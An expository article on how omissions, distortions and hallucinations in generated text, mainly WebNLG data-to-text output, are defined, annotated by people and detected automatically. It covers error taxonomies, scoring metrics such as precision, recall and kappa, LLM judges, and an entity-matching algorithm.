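# Automatic and manual annotation of omissions, distortions and hallucinations in generated text

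## What is annotated and how a detector is scored

Data-to-text generation turns structured data, such as a table or database records, into prose. Summarisation and translation start from a document instead. In all three tasks, a program can leave out something in the input (an omission), express it incorrectly (a distortion), or write something that the input does not contain (an addition). Many authors use the word "hallucination" for additions, and some use it for distortions as well.

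Researchers count these errors to compare systems and to find out where a system fails. People can count them by reading each text against its input, but this is slow. In *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024) report that student annotators spent 587 hours labelling 12,886 short texts. An algorithm had already labelled all 71,644 texts in the same collection. An automatic annotator, or detector, can be anything from a string-matching script to a large language model with a list of questions. Detectors are inexpensive but make mistakes, so most of the work in this field is about when automatic labels can replace human ones, and for which errors.

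### A small graph and a faulty text

Much of the evidence comes from text generated from RDF graphs. RDF (Resource Description Framework) is a standard way of writing down facts for use on the web. The W3C specification *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) defines an RDF graph as a set of triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. People who work on text generation usually call the predicate a property and the subjects and objects entities. An entity can be a person, a place, a date or a number, and it counts as one entity even if it occurs in several triples.

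*Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) gives a graph of three triples, all with the American astronaut John E Blaha as their subject. The property birthDate links him to the object 1942-08-26, birthPlace to San Antonio, and occupation to fighter pilot.

Since Blaha counts only once, the graph has four entities. A correct text has to mention the man, the date, the city and the job, and connect them correctly. Suppose a system instead writes "John E Blaya, born on 26 August 1942, worked as a fighter pilot and later joined NASA." Leaving out San Antonio is an omission, and the wrong letter in the surname is a distortion. The clause about NASA is an addition because the graph contains no such triple, even though Blaha did join NASA. The new date format is not an error, although a crude string-matching detector could well flag it.

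### The WebNLG task

The Blaha graph belongs to WebNLG, a standard dataset for generation from RDF. Gardent and colleagues built it from DBpedia, a knowledge base that draws on Wikipedia. A program selected coherent sets of one to seven triples, and paid contributors on a crowdsourcing platform wrote the texts. They began with sentences for single triples, then merged such sentences into one natural text for each larger graph. Five more people then answered three questions about each merged text: whether it was fluent, whether it was grammatical, and whether it contained "all and only the information from the data". A text was rejected if any one question received three negative answers, and this check removed 8.7% of the corpus. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) describes the version used in the first public competition, which had 25,298 pairs of graph and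 text, 9,674 distinct graphs and an average text length of about 23 words.

Omissions can be counted when a text must express all and only the content it is given. Perez-Beltrachini and Gardent (2017), in *Analysing Data-To-Text Generation Benchmarks*, state this requirement for any surface realiser, a program that puts given content into words. Because the program does not choose its content, every entity in the input graph should appear in the text, every missing one is an error, and the number of possible omissions is known in advance. A summary is supposed to leave out most of the document, so somebody has to decide what it should have kept before its omissions can be counted.

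The WikiBio dataset lacks this requirement. It pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia biography with the article's first sentence, whose writer had no obligation to cover the box. Perez-Beltrachini and Gardent read 50 of its pairs about astronauts and found none in which data and text matched. In 30% the text lacked some of the data, and in the other 70% it both lacked data and added content. A system trained on such pairs learns to omit data and add content, and its omissions are hard to call mistakes.

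WebNLG's human-written reference texts also contained errors. Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues (2020) report in *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task* that the organisers corrected spelling in about 5,600 texts and added missing content to some texts, so a few references had omissions. The organisers dropped crowdworker verification for newly collected texts. They relied instead on a spellchecker and quality checks, mainly that the text mentioned the entities, and edited by hand when they found a problem.

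In 2020, the competition organisers asked human judges to rate texts on five criteria, using a slider from 0 to 100, instead of asking for counts. Three of the criteria correspond roughly to omission, addition and distortion: whether the text covers all the predicates in the data, whether it describes only those predicates, and whether it gives them the right subjects and objects. An average of 90 could come from many slightly imperfect texts or from a few very bad ones. By the 2023 edition, the organisers were asking about omissions and additions directly, on 100 samples, as Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) recount in *XQDT*.

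### Units of counting

The error rate of the faulty text about Blaha depends on the unit counted. Per text, it is 100%, since the only text contains an error. Per entity, it is 50%, since one of the four entities is missing and another is misspelt. The NASA clause is not counted here, because it matches no entity in the input. In span annotation, the annotator marks the exact words that are wrong, here "Blaya" and "later joined NASA", which make up 4 of the 17 words, or 24%. San Antonio is not counted this time, because a missing city leaves no words to mark. An annotator who marks the whole name and the whole clause, including "and", gets 7 words, or 41%.

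With real data the choice of unit can even reverse a comparison. Part of the collection that Faille and colleagues annotated consists of texts that BART, a neural language model, generated from graphs in a second dataset, KELM. Among 3,259 of these texts the annotators found at least one distortion in 97% and at least one omission in 81%, so per text distortions are the commoner error. Per entity the order is the other way round, with 4,459 omissions and 3,450 distortions, because a text with omissions often has several. (Neither percentage describes BART's output in general. The annotators concentrated on texts in which the algorithm had already found an omission.)

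Counts per text also depend on input length. If a system drops each triple with probability p, independently of the others, then a text for n triples has an omission with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for missing triples in the output of T5-large, an older model that they had fine-tuned on WebNLG. The language model flagged 3% of the texts for graphs of one or two triples and 27% of those for four or more. A constant risk of 2% per triple would fit the 3%, but it would give only 13% even at seven triples. So T5-large seems more likely to drop any given triple when the graph is larger. A single rate per text for the full dataset would mix this effect with that of simply having more triples to drop.

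People also draw the boundaries of spans differently. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) took 154 English model outputs that several annotators had marked for hallucinations and scored each annotator against the majority of the others. The average score was 0.29 when only identical spans counted as a match and 0.65 when overlapping characters earned partial credit. They also give an example in which the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or sentences and on the metric used with each. We also can't convert a number of faulty texts into a number of spans, since a text can contain several errors, as do 22.1% of the hallucinated answers in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus of answers to Arabic questions.

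### The confusion matrix

Researchers score a detector by comparing its labels with reference labels, usually human ones, on the same items. They record the results in a table called a confusion matrix. In a study by Priyanka and colleagues, one author read T5-large's texts for 110 WebNLG graphs and recorded whether each text was unfaithful to its graph, meaning that it contained an unsupported fact, a wrong entity or a wrong relation. The language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered the same questions as an automatic judge. The counts below follow from the figures reported in the study.

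| | Human: error | Human: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the text | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Judge does not flag it | 3 | 86 | 89 |
| Total | 14 | 96 | 110 |

The base rate is the true share of texts with an error, here 14 of 110, or 13%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 11 of 21, or 52%. Recall is the share of texts with an error that the judge flags, 11 of 14, or 79%. Specificity is the share of correct texts that the judge does not flag, 86 of 96, or 90%. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which comes to 0.63. It does not count the 86 correct texts that the judge left unflagged.

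Almost half of the judge's flags are false alarms, despite a specificity of 90%, because correct texts outnumber faulty ones by about seven to one. The small share of correct texts that it wrongly flags is therefore nearly as many texts as the large share of faulty ones that it catches. With the same recall and specificity, precision would fall to about 7% if only one text in a hundred contained an error. Precision measured on one dataset therefore does not carry over to another in which errors are rarer, or to a better text-generation system on the same dataset. Using the judge's flags to estimate the error rate would also give 19% (21 of 110), compared with 13% from the human labels.

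All of these figures depend on what the reference labels count as an error. Faille and colleagues give an example with six entities, in which the text omits Turkey and distorts two others, changing the name Nurhan Atasoy to "Guran Ataturk" and getting the title of an award wrong. Their algorithm flagged Turkey and Nurhan Atasoy. If only omissions count as errors, one of the two flags is correct and no omission was missed, so precision is 50% and recall 100%. If distortions count too, both flags are correct but the award was missed, so precision is 100% and recall 67%.

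The reference labels can also be wrong. In the study by Priyanka and colleagues, a second author adjudicated the disputed cases and could see the judges' explanations, which may have biased some decisions in the judges' favour. If the annotator and the judges all missed an error, nobody recorded it, which is why Priyanka and colleagues call their recall figures upper bounds.

### Agreement beyond chance

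The simplest summary of the matrix is the share of texts on which judge and human agree, which is 88% (11 plus 86, or 97 of 110). A script that never flagged anything would do almost as well, at 87%, because it would agree with the human on all 96 correct texts.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

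The expected agreement is computed from the table's row and column totals. The judge flags 21/110 of the texts and the human 14/110, so if their decisions were independent, both would flag a text with probability 21/110 × 14/110 = 0.024, and neither would flag it with probability 89/110 × 96/110 = 0.706. The sum is 0.730, and kappa is (0.882 − 0.730) / (1 − 0.730) = 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance; the script that never flags gets 0. Unlike precision and recall, kappa stays the same if the two annotators are swapped, so it can also be used to compare two humans when neither is treated as the reference.

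Priyanka and colleagues ran the same judge on texts that Nemotron-3-Ultra, a much larger and newer model, wrote for the same 110 graphs. Judge and human again agreed on 97 texts, yet kappa was only 0.07. The human found nine faulty texts. The judge flagged six, and only one of those was among the nine. Rare errors affect kappa in ways that need separate treatment, but the low value is fair here because the judge was close to useless at detecting that model's mistakes.

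### Why the answer depends on the error

Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, measured omissions in WebNLG output both manually and automatically. Six experts annotated the texts that three systems generated for 100 randomly chosen graphs, and a language model, Llama 3.3, judged the same systems on the whole test set.

| System | Texts with an omission, experts | Texts with an omission, Llama 3.3 as judge |
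|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3, prompted | 6% | 8% |
| Rule-based program | 6% | 11% |

Both columns put BART far behind, so the automatic one is enough to identify the worst system. But it doesn't reliably measure how badly BART does. A random sample of 100 has an uncertainty of about nine percentage points either way around 25%, which is too small to explain the difference from 53%. The experts also rated the rule-based program level with Llama 3.3, whereas the automatic judge, which was the same model as one of the competitors, rated the program lower.

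The type of error affects detection at least as much as the system does. Of the 110 T5-large texts in Priyanka and colleagues' study, 11 omitted at least one triple, and the DeepSeek judge caught 10 of them, identifying the same missing triples as the human annotator. It did far worse on what they call unsupported elaboration, which is plausible content that the graph does not state, like the NASA clause in the text about Blaha. The human annotator found twelve cases of it across T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra, of which DeepSeek and a second judge model flagged one.

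## Omission, addition and distortion as error categories

Researchers define these error types differently, so the same text can contain two errors under one scheme and none under another. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, shows this by applying three earlier schemes to four faulty outputs for the same small input. The input says that some x is a restaurant, its food is Italian, and its price is low. A correct output would be "x is an affordable Italian restaurant".

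In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner (2020) define a text as containing a hallucination if it does not follow from the input, and an omission if some of the input does not follow from the text.

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the data describe the Pickwick hotel as moderately priced, "in a high price range" is intrinsic and "in San Diego" is extrinsic. They point out that extrinsic content may be true and even useful, though most researchers distrust it because nobody can verify it from the source. Their two categories do not cover omissions.

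Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, designed their scheme for computer-generated basketball reports of about 300 words. Annotators mark the faulty words and assign one of six categories: incorrect number, incorrect name, incorrect word of any other kind, context error (a phrase that misleads because of the surrounding text), not checkable, and other. They check the text against what really happened, regardless of what the input contained. If a program with no data on future fixtures invents a team's next game and is right by chance, they don't mark an error. For the same reason, the clause about Blaha joining NASA would not count as an error.

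| Output: "x is ..." | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an Italian restaurant" | Omission | No label | No label |
| "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | Hallucination | Extrinsic | Incorrect word |
| "a veggie restaurant" | Hallucination and omission | Extrinsic | Incorrect word |
| "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | Hallucination and omission | Intrinsic | No label |

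Dušek and Kasner's labels do not distinguish the veggie restaurant from the Norwegian one. Those of Ji and colleagues do, but they give "a veggie restaurant" the same label as "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", although the shorter text lacks two of the three facts. The last column is the least certain. Van Deemter concedes in a footnote that "veggie" might be classed as not checkable and "Norwegian" as an incorrect name. A wrong cuisine also seems to fit the category for incorrect words. Under Thomson and Reiter's own rule, "veggie" is an error only if the real restaurant serves meat.

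Some researchers check entailment in one direction only. For *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition in detecting hallucinations, five annotators per item judged whether the system's output followed from a reference text. With a correct reference, "an Italian restaurant" passes this test and the other three texts all count as hallucinations.

### A logical scheme

Van Deemter combines the first two schemes by keeping both directions of "follows from" and adding a separate category for contradiction. The table below applies his categories to the restaurant and to a weather report whose input gives a temperature above 22 °C.

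| Output compared with input | Output follows from input | Input follows from output | Restaurant | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | Yes | Yes | "affordable Italian" | "above 22" |
| Too weak | Yes | No | "Italian" | "above 21" |
| Too strong | No | Yes | "affordable veggie Italian" | "above 23" |
| Independent | No | No | "veggie" | "below 25" |
| Contradictory | No | No | "affordable Norwegian" | "below 22" |

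The last two rows have the same answers, so a two-way check reports omission plus hallucination for both. If a text contradicts its input, the two cannot both be true, so neither follows from the other (provided that neither contradicts itself). Every such contradiction therefore fails the check in both directions, even if it consists of a single wrong word.

If the input describes a cheap Italian restaurant, the text "a veggie restaurant" fails the entailment check in both directions because it adds "vegetarian" and omits "cheap" and "Italian". A cheap Italian steakhouse would make the input true and the text false, and an expensive vegetarian Indian restaurant would do the opposite. "A Norwegian restaurant" also fails in both directions, but it contradicts the input, assuming that a restaurant has only one cuisine. The difference is whether the text and input could be true together. A cheap,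 vegetarian Italian restaurant would satisfy both in the first case, but no restaurant could in the second. Entailment models output a separate label for contradiction, but Dušek and Kasner count anything short of entailment as a failed check.

The assumption about cuisines matters more in RDF graphs, where one property can have several values. "Born in Houston" contradicts the graph about Blaha because a person has only one birthplace, but "worked as a teacher" does not, even if it replaces "fighter pilot", because a person can have several occupations. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, defines a contradiction as an error that one can refute from the input alone. Under a strict reading, even the wrong birthplace would not be a contradiction, since the graph contains no rule that a person has only one birthplace.

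Van Deemter also covers outputs that are odd regardless of the input. "x is Italian or not" is a special case of too weak, because it follows from any input and conveys nothing. "A veggie steak restaurant" contradicts itself, and he treats it as a special case of too strong. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including the whole input, so this text would pass the check for omissions even though it doesn't mention the price.

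### What the logical scheme leaves out

Van Deemter admits that his categories record whether information is missing, but not how much. "A Norwegian restaurant" falls into the same category as "an affordable Norwegian restaurant", although it also omits the price. Checking the input facts one at a time, as Dušek and Kasner do, partly solves this, because it would find two missing facts in the shorter text and one in the longer. Van Deemter also admits that classical logic ignores what a text is about. "The cat is on the mat" is logically independent of the restaurant data, so it falls into the same category as "a veggie restaurant".

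Vague words are harder to check. For example, it is unclear whether a temperature above 22 °C justifies saying "it's a warm day". *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) mentions a similar problem in tourism texts, where a description might call an attraction close when it is 10 km away. A yes-or-no check needs a cut-off, and neither the data nor the dictionary gives one, so human annotators can also disagree about such cases.

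A text can imply things that it does not state, which linguists call implicature. One basketball report names the Grizzlies' leading scorer and then says that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team, so the statement would pass a literal check but mislead most readers. A literal check might also reject an acceptable metaphor, such as a forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine", because the input mentions no walls. Van Deemter therefore wants "follows from" to include what a reader would understand. Reiter goes further and would count any statement that misleads readers as a hallucination, even if it is literally true.

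Such a rule makes it harder to distinguish omissions from hallucinations. Van Deemter gives the example of a weather forecast that does not mention a hurricane. Listeners will conclude that no hurricane is coming, so the omission produces a false belief, much as a false statement would.

His own annotation work also departed from the logical scheme. In a pilot study, commercial advertisements contained praise such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", which no input data could entail. He and his colleagues encouraged annotators to ignore it because an unhappy customer could hardly prove it false in court. They were therefore judging the texts by something closer to real-world truth, or at least legal risk, instead of agreement with the input.

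### Distortion and the repair test

Misspelt names are awkward for any logical definition. When the system that Faille and colleagues studied wrote "Guran Ataturk" for Nurhan Atasoy, it was, strictly speaking, making a claim about somebody else. That claim is independent of the input, like the one about the cat, yet any reader who has the data can see which name the text should have contained. Van Deemter accepts that his scheme needs to treat typos and wrong names separately in some way.

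Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, define the categories in a way that covers this case. They compared 15 annotation schemes from translation, summarisation and data-to-text generation and found almost complete agreement on three top-level types: omission, addition and substitution, which is their word for distortion. Each type has its own repair:

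- An omission is content that should be in the text and is not, where no words in the text are a failed attempt to express it. Adding words fixes it.
- An addition is content in the text that does not belong there and is not a failed attempt to express something in the input. Removing words fixes it.
- A substitution is a failed attempt to express something in the input. Replacing words fixes it.

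By these definitions, "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" has one error, a substitution, and changing one word repairs it. Huidrom and Belz rule out describing a substitution as an omission plus an addition, which is how the two-way check describes it. They also treat distinctions like Thomson and Reiter's between number and name errors as a separate dimension, because a number can be missing, superfluous or wrong. When they published the taxonomy, they had not yet tested whether people could apply it.

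The definitions might be difficult to apply to "a veggie restaurant". Van Deemter treats being vegetarian as a matter of style, separate from the cuisine. On that reading there are three errors, because "veggie" is an addition and the cuisine and the price are omissions. Another annotator might take "veggie" as a failed attempt to express the cuisine and count two errors, a substitution and an omission. Either set of repairs leads to the same correct sentence. The definitions depend on what the words are intended to convey, but a generated text includes no record of intention, so the annotator has to infer it from the wording.

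Thomson and Reiter found the same ambiguity in basketball reports. Suppose Lou Williams scored 14 points and had 1 rebound, while Solomon Hill scored 30 and had 6. The sentence "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds" then has either two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter tell annotators to choose the reading with the fewest mistakes, which here is the wrong name. This rule doesn't help when two readings have the same number of mistakes. For example, "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" can be corrected by changing either the player or the team.

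In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark of answers to questions about images, annotators similarly mark only the minimum number of characters that someone would have to edit or delete. The repairs do not include inserting words, so the annotations do not record omissions.

Annotators also need to know how wrong a rendering must be before it counts as distorted. Faille and colleagues asked theirs to mark each input entity as mentioned, not mentioned, or distorted. A missing accent, as in "Cremazie station" for "Crémazie station", still counted as a mention, and so did "Appleton" without its state. So did "125 m" for 125800 mm, although it is 80 cm short. "Lionsburg" for Lionsgate was a distortion, as were 1996 for 1997 and "St Louis, Mississippi" for the city in Missouri. Another team could reasonably make any of these choices differently, and each one changes the error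 counts.

Distortions and intrinsic hallucinations are easy to confuse. Huidrom (2025), in *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, maps intrinsic hallucination to substitution and extrinsic hallucination to addition. The mapping works for "Norwegian", but not when a text calls a fighter pilot a teacher, because that is a distortion without a contradiction. Ji and colleagues' examples do not always fit their own definition. They class "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" as an intrinsic hallucination when it translates a Chinese sentence meaning that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday, but the two sentences do not contradict each other. The translation is clearly a failed attempt at the original, which suggests that they were also relying on an idea of distortion.

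### Annotating wrong values without a label for them

Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024), in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, applied a version of the taxonomy to WebNLG texts. They took 30 texts from each of 15 systems, and 15 annotators each labelled omissions, additions and repetitions in 30 texts. The researchers dropped substitution because early trials had shown that it was too demanding for annotators to mark reliably, as Huidrom explains in a footnote to her thesis.

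However, the definitions of the remaining labels, omission and addition, still excluded failed attempts to express the input. If the input has the date 2006-12-31 and the text has "31st July 2016", the date is not an omission, because some words attempt to express it, and those words are not an addition, because they correspond to something in the input. Annotators following the definitions would have to leave the wrong date unmarked. Additional notes instructed them to mark it twice, as an omission in the input and as an addition in the text, a description that Huidrom and Belz had ruled out a year earlier. The notes required the same for "hotel bella sky copenhagen", where the input has "AC Hotel Bella Sky Copenhagen". Annotators who overlooked the notes might well have marked such cases once or not at all.

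Annotators mark each wrong value as both an omission and an addition, which raises both counts. If a system produces o real omissions, a real additions and k wrong values, the annotators record o + k omissions and a + k additions. Huidrom and colleagues report a correlation of 0.715 between the two totals across the 15 systems and suggest a common cause, perhaps that neural systems compensate for missing content by adding something unexpected. But the marking rule by itself tends to produce a positive correlation whenever some systems get more values wrong than others. Much of the correlation also comes from two systems with many errors of both types, NILC and Huawei Noah's Ark Lab. Without them, the published counts give a correlation of only 0.36.

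The difference between the addition and omission totals is more informative than the totals themselves, because a wrong value marked as both an omission and an addition raises each total by one. The annotators marked 26 additions and 13 omissions in the texts by GPT-3.5. Even if every omission came from a wrong value, 13 additions would remain. This is only approximate, because annotators were told to mark the subject, property and object separately when a whole triple was missing, so one missing fact could count as three omissions.

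### Where each error can be marked

An omission leaves no words in the generated text to mark, so Huidrom and Belz have annotators link a place in the input to a place in the generated text, and either place can be empty.

| Error | Mark in the input | Mark in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The missing content | An empty position, roughly where it should be |
| Addition | An empty position | The superfluous words |
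| Substitution | The content that the text gets wrong | The wrong words |

The position of missing content in the text is partly arbitrary. In "x is an Italian restaurant", the missing price could go before "Italian" or in a new clause at the end. Huidrom and colleagues simplified the procedure in their 2024 study by having annotators mark omissions only on the triples, and additions and repetitions only in the text.

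Schemes that mark only the input or only the generated text cannot record all three types of error. Thomson and Reiter found 418 errors in 21 basketball reports, but none could be an omission because annotators could mark only words in the report. In the scheme of Faille and colleagues, annotators label input entities, so they can record omissions and distortions but not additions. The check by Dušek and Kasner covers both the input and the text, but it identifies each omitted fact and flags hallucination only for the text as a whole.

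Whether an error is marked on the input or the output also determines what kind of rate one can calculate. Omissions can be given as a share of the input's entities or triples, but additions cannot be given as a similar share because there is no fixed number of places where a system might add something. Huidrom and colleagues report 0.305 additions per input triple for the two large language models in their study, the highest rate of any type of system. This figure is an average count, not the share of triples with errors, because the text for a single triple could contain several additions.

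## Finding missing entities by matching them to the text

The algorithm that Faille and colleagues ran over their 71,644 texts in 2024 comes from *Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation* (Faille, Gatt and Gardent, 2021), which introduced it to compare 25 systems from the WebNLG competitions of 2017 and 2020. About half of those systems were built on pretrained language models such as BART and T5, and the rest were rule-based programs or older statistical and neural models. Many of the 25 systems omitted entities so often that a fairly simple search could identify the worst systems.

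Researchers have since moved on to other detectors. *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning* (Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent, 2025) estimates omissions and additions with an entailment model, and Lango and Dušek prompt a large language model to answer 1 or 0 for each text. The older matcher is still instructive because all its steps are visible, so one can often trace a wrong label to the rule that produced it.

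### Entity-based semantic adequacy

The method starts from a minimal requirement, which is that a text must mention every entity in its graph at least once. Entity-based semantic adequacy (ESA) is the share of entities that meet it:

ESA = (input entities with a detected mention) / (all input entities)

One WebNLG graph describes the 11th Mississippi Infantry Monument, established in 2000 in Adams County, Pennsylvania, which has Cumberland County to its north. CycleGT, a 2020 system, wrote that the monument "is located in Cumberland County, Pennsylvania". The text mentions three of the graph's four entities, so its ESA is 0.75. A human annotator would probably call this a distortion because the text gives the wrong county, but the score only reflects the absence of Adams County.

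Faille and colleagues also report the share of texts with at least one undetected entity, and systems look much worse on this measure. Amazon's 2020 entry had an average ESA of 0.98, yet 10% of its texts had at least one undetected entity.

Neither measure covers the properties, which make up a third of every triple. For example, another of CycleGT's graphs gives two recording locations for an album, San Francisco and St. Louis, Missouri. CycleGT's text places the album in San Francisco, then says the city "is the location of St. Louis, Missouri". This text still has a perfect score because the matcher found all the entities.

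### The matching steps

The matcher first runs an entity linker, a program that recognises names in a text and connects them to entries in a knowledge base. Faille and colleagues used one called REL and kept only the links to entities in the input graph. A wrong link can make the matcher report an entity as missing when the text does mention it. In an example from Faille's doctoral thesis, *Data-Based Natural Language Generation* (2023), the linker assigned the word "Turkish" to the entity Turkey. The graph also contained the entity Turkish people, which the matcher reported as missing because no words were left to match it.

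The second step compares spellings. The matcher computes the edit distance between each entity and every run of consecutive words in the text, up to one word longer than the longest entity name. The edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. The matcher divides this distance by the length of the string to get a value between 0 and 1, and accepts matches with values up to 0.4, a threshold that Faille and colleagues chose by experiment.

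A threshold of 0.4 is generous, since up to two-fifths of the characters can be wrong. This explains why the matcher flagged Nurhan Atasoy's name but not her award, although the text had both wrong. Turning "Nurhan_Atasoy" into "Guran Ataturk" takes 7 edits over 13 characters, a distance of 0.54. The text also calls the State Award for Superior Achievement the "State Award for Superior Excellence". That takes 13 edits over 36 characters, a distance of only 0.36, so the matcher accepts it as a mention. (Each underscore in the entity's name counts as one edit here, as in the distances printed in the thesis.) The matcher can therefore accept a long name even when one word is completely wrong. It can also miss errors in short numbers, because one wrong digit in a four-digit year gives a distance of 0.25. The annotators in the 2024 study counted 1996 for 1997 as a distortion, but on spelling alone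 the matcher would count it as a mention.

The matcher also makes mistakes because of the order in which it assigns words to entities. According to Faille's pseudocode, it finds the run of words and the entity with the smallest distance between them, and assigns those words to that entity. It then rules out all runs that overlap those words and repeats the search until the smallest remaining distance exceeds 0.4. The procedure is greedy, meaning it never revises an earlier choice.

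To handle names with several forms, Faille and colleagues added a dictionary of synonyms, built from DBpedia aliases and handwritten rules for frequent kinds of entity, such as places and quantities. An alias that is too broad can hide an omission. In one printed output, the matcher accepted the word "German" as a perfect match for the German Empire, presumably because of the dictionary. A text that only described a person as German would then seem to mention the empire.

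The matcher handles pronouns separately because they share no spelling with the entity they refer to. It uses Stanza, a language-processing toolkit, to find which earlier expression a pronoun refers to. If Stanza leaves a pronoun unresolved, the matcher assigns it to the root of the graph, the entity that the other triples describe. This is usually right in texts of one or two sentences about a single person or place, but it can hide a missing or misspelt root entity. If the text about Nurhan Atasoy had contained an unresolved "she", the matcher would have assigned the pronoun to Atasoy and not flagged the wrong name.

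The dateparser library converts dates in the text and the graph into a common format. The matcher can then recognise "26 August 1942" as 1942-08-26, which a plain string comparison would miss. The matcher also filters the results by the entity type that the graph requires.

Finally, the matcher combines the mentions from these steps. If two methods propose the same or overlapping words, it keeps the mention with the lower edit distance, or the longer mention if the distances are equal.

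The table shows the result for a text that the 2020 system FBConvAI generated about the footballer Aleksandr Prudnikov. The text mentions all six entities in the graph. It ends with the claim that he "plays for FC Terek Grozny, the ground of which, is based in Grozny".

| Entity in the graph | Words that the matcher found | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Prudnikov | "Aleksandr Prudnikov", "His", "he" | Entity linker, pronoun step |
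| FC Spartak Moscow | "FC Spartak Moscow" | Entity linker |
| FC Amkar Perm | "FC Amkar Perm" | Entity linker |
| 185.0 (centimetres) | "185" | Spelling, distance 0.25 |
| Grozny | "Grozny", twice | Spelling, distance 0; entity linker |
| FC Terek Grozny | None | Flagged as missing |

The greedy assignment causes the false alarm about the club. The last word of "FC Terek Grozny" matches the city exactly, with a distance of 0. The club's full name has a distance of about 0.13 because of the two underscores, so the matcher assigns "Grozny" to the city first. The club's name then overlaps with a word the matcher has already used, so it is discarded.

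The same rule probably affected a text about the Acharya Institute of Technology, whose graph has six entities. The text never mentions one of them, the All India Council for Technical Education. The text's ESA is 0.67, so a second entity must also have gone undetected. This is almost certainly the city of Bangalore, which appears only in the institute's address. The address is itself an entity, so those words would have been matched to it instead.

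### Validation on human-written texts

Faille and colleagues tested the matcher on 25,173 pairs of graphs and human-written texts. The reference labels came from Castro Ferreira, Moussallem and colleagues (2018), in *Enriching the WebNLG corpus*, who manually replaced every expression for an entity with a tag. A script then compared the tagged text with the original to recover the expressions. Two of the researchers each tagged half of the texts and discussed only the difficult cases with the others, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators. The 2018 paper covers 20,370 texts and leaves out the test set. Faille and colleagues seem to have used a later, larger release.

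They counted a detected mention as correct if it matched a human-marked mention. The results depend on how exact the match has to be:

| Match required | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Identical words | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Edit distance of at most 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Some of the difference comes from where a mention begins. Castro Ferreira and colleagues include "The" in the mention "The Appleton International Airport". A matcher that returned the name without "The" would fail the exact comparison but pass the looser one, with a distance of 0.12. The looser comparison would not help with a short name such as "BBC", which has a distance of 0.57 from "the BBC".

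These figures measure how well the matcher finds mentions, not how well it detects omissions. For example, one reference text in the corpus reads, "Aleksandra Kovač began her musical career in 1990, she performs soul music." It contains five mentions of three entities, because "her" and "she" also refer to Kovač. A matcher that missed both pronouns would have a recall of 60%, but it would still find every entity at least once, so it would not wrongly report any as omitted.

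If the matcher overlooks the only mention of an entity, it reports a false omission, so low recall on mentions lowers precision on omissions. The matcher can also hide a real omission by accepting the wrong words as a mention, so low precision on mentions lowers recall on omissions. The size of these effects depends on how often the texts repeat an entity. Of the 86,345 expressions that Castro Ferreira and colleagues collected, 73% are names, 22% descriptions and 5% pronouns. The matcher is unlikely to recognize a description that shares no words with the name, but this causes a false omission only if the name does not appear elsewhere in the text.

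The human-written texts also contain few omissions, so they could hardly be used to test omission detection. When Faille and colleagues later compared the matcher's flags with manually labelled omissions in BART's output, the matcher's precision was 0.52 and its recall 0.66.

The validation also has a smaller problem. During the evaluation, Faille and colleagues looked for entities the matcher had missed and added them to the synonym dictionary, which partly fitted the dictionary to the texts on which they scored the matcher. They report that these additions improved detection only slightly, so the results are probably not inflated by much.

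### False alarms on system output

With the matcher, Faille and colleagues could compare systems from two competitions without writing or collecting reference texts. The share of texts with at least one undetected entity ranged from 10% to 77% in 2017 and from 3% to 51% in 2020, when the average was 17% and the median was 10%. The improvement is large, although the test sets were different.

The results also differed from scores on BLEU, a standard metric that counts the word sequences a text shares with human-written references. TGen ranked sixth of the 16 systems on BLEU in 2020, but 22% of its texts had an undetected entity. RALI, a rule-based program, ranked eleventh on BLEU, but only 3% of its texts had one. Rule-based programs can include a lexicon with wording for each entity, so they are unlikely to omit one, but their phrasing may differ from that of the references.

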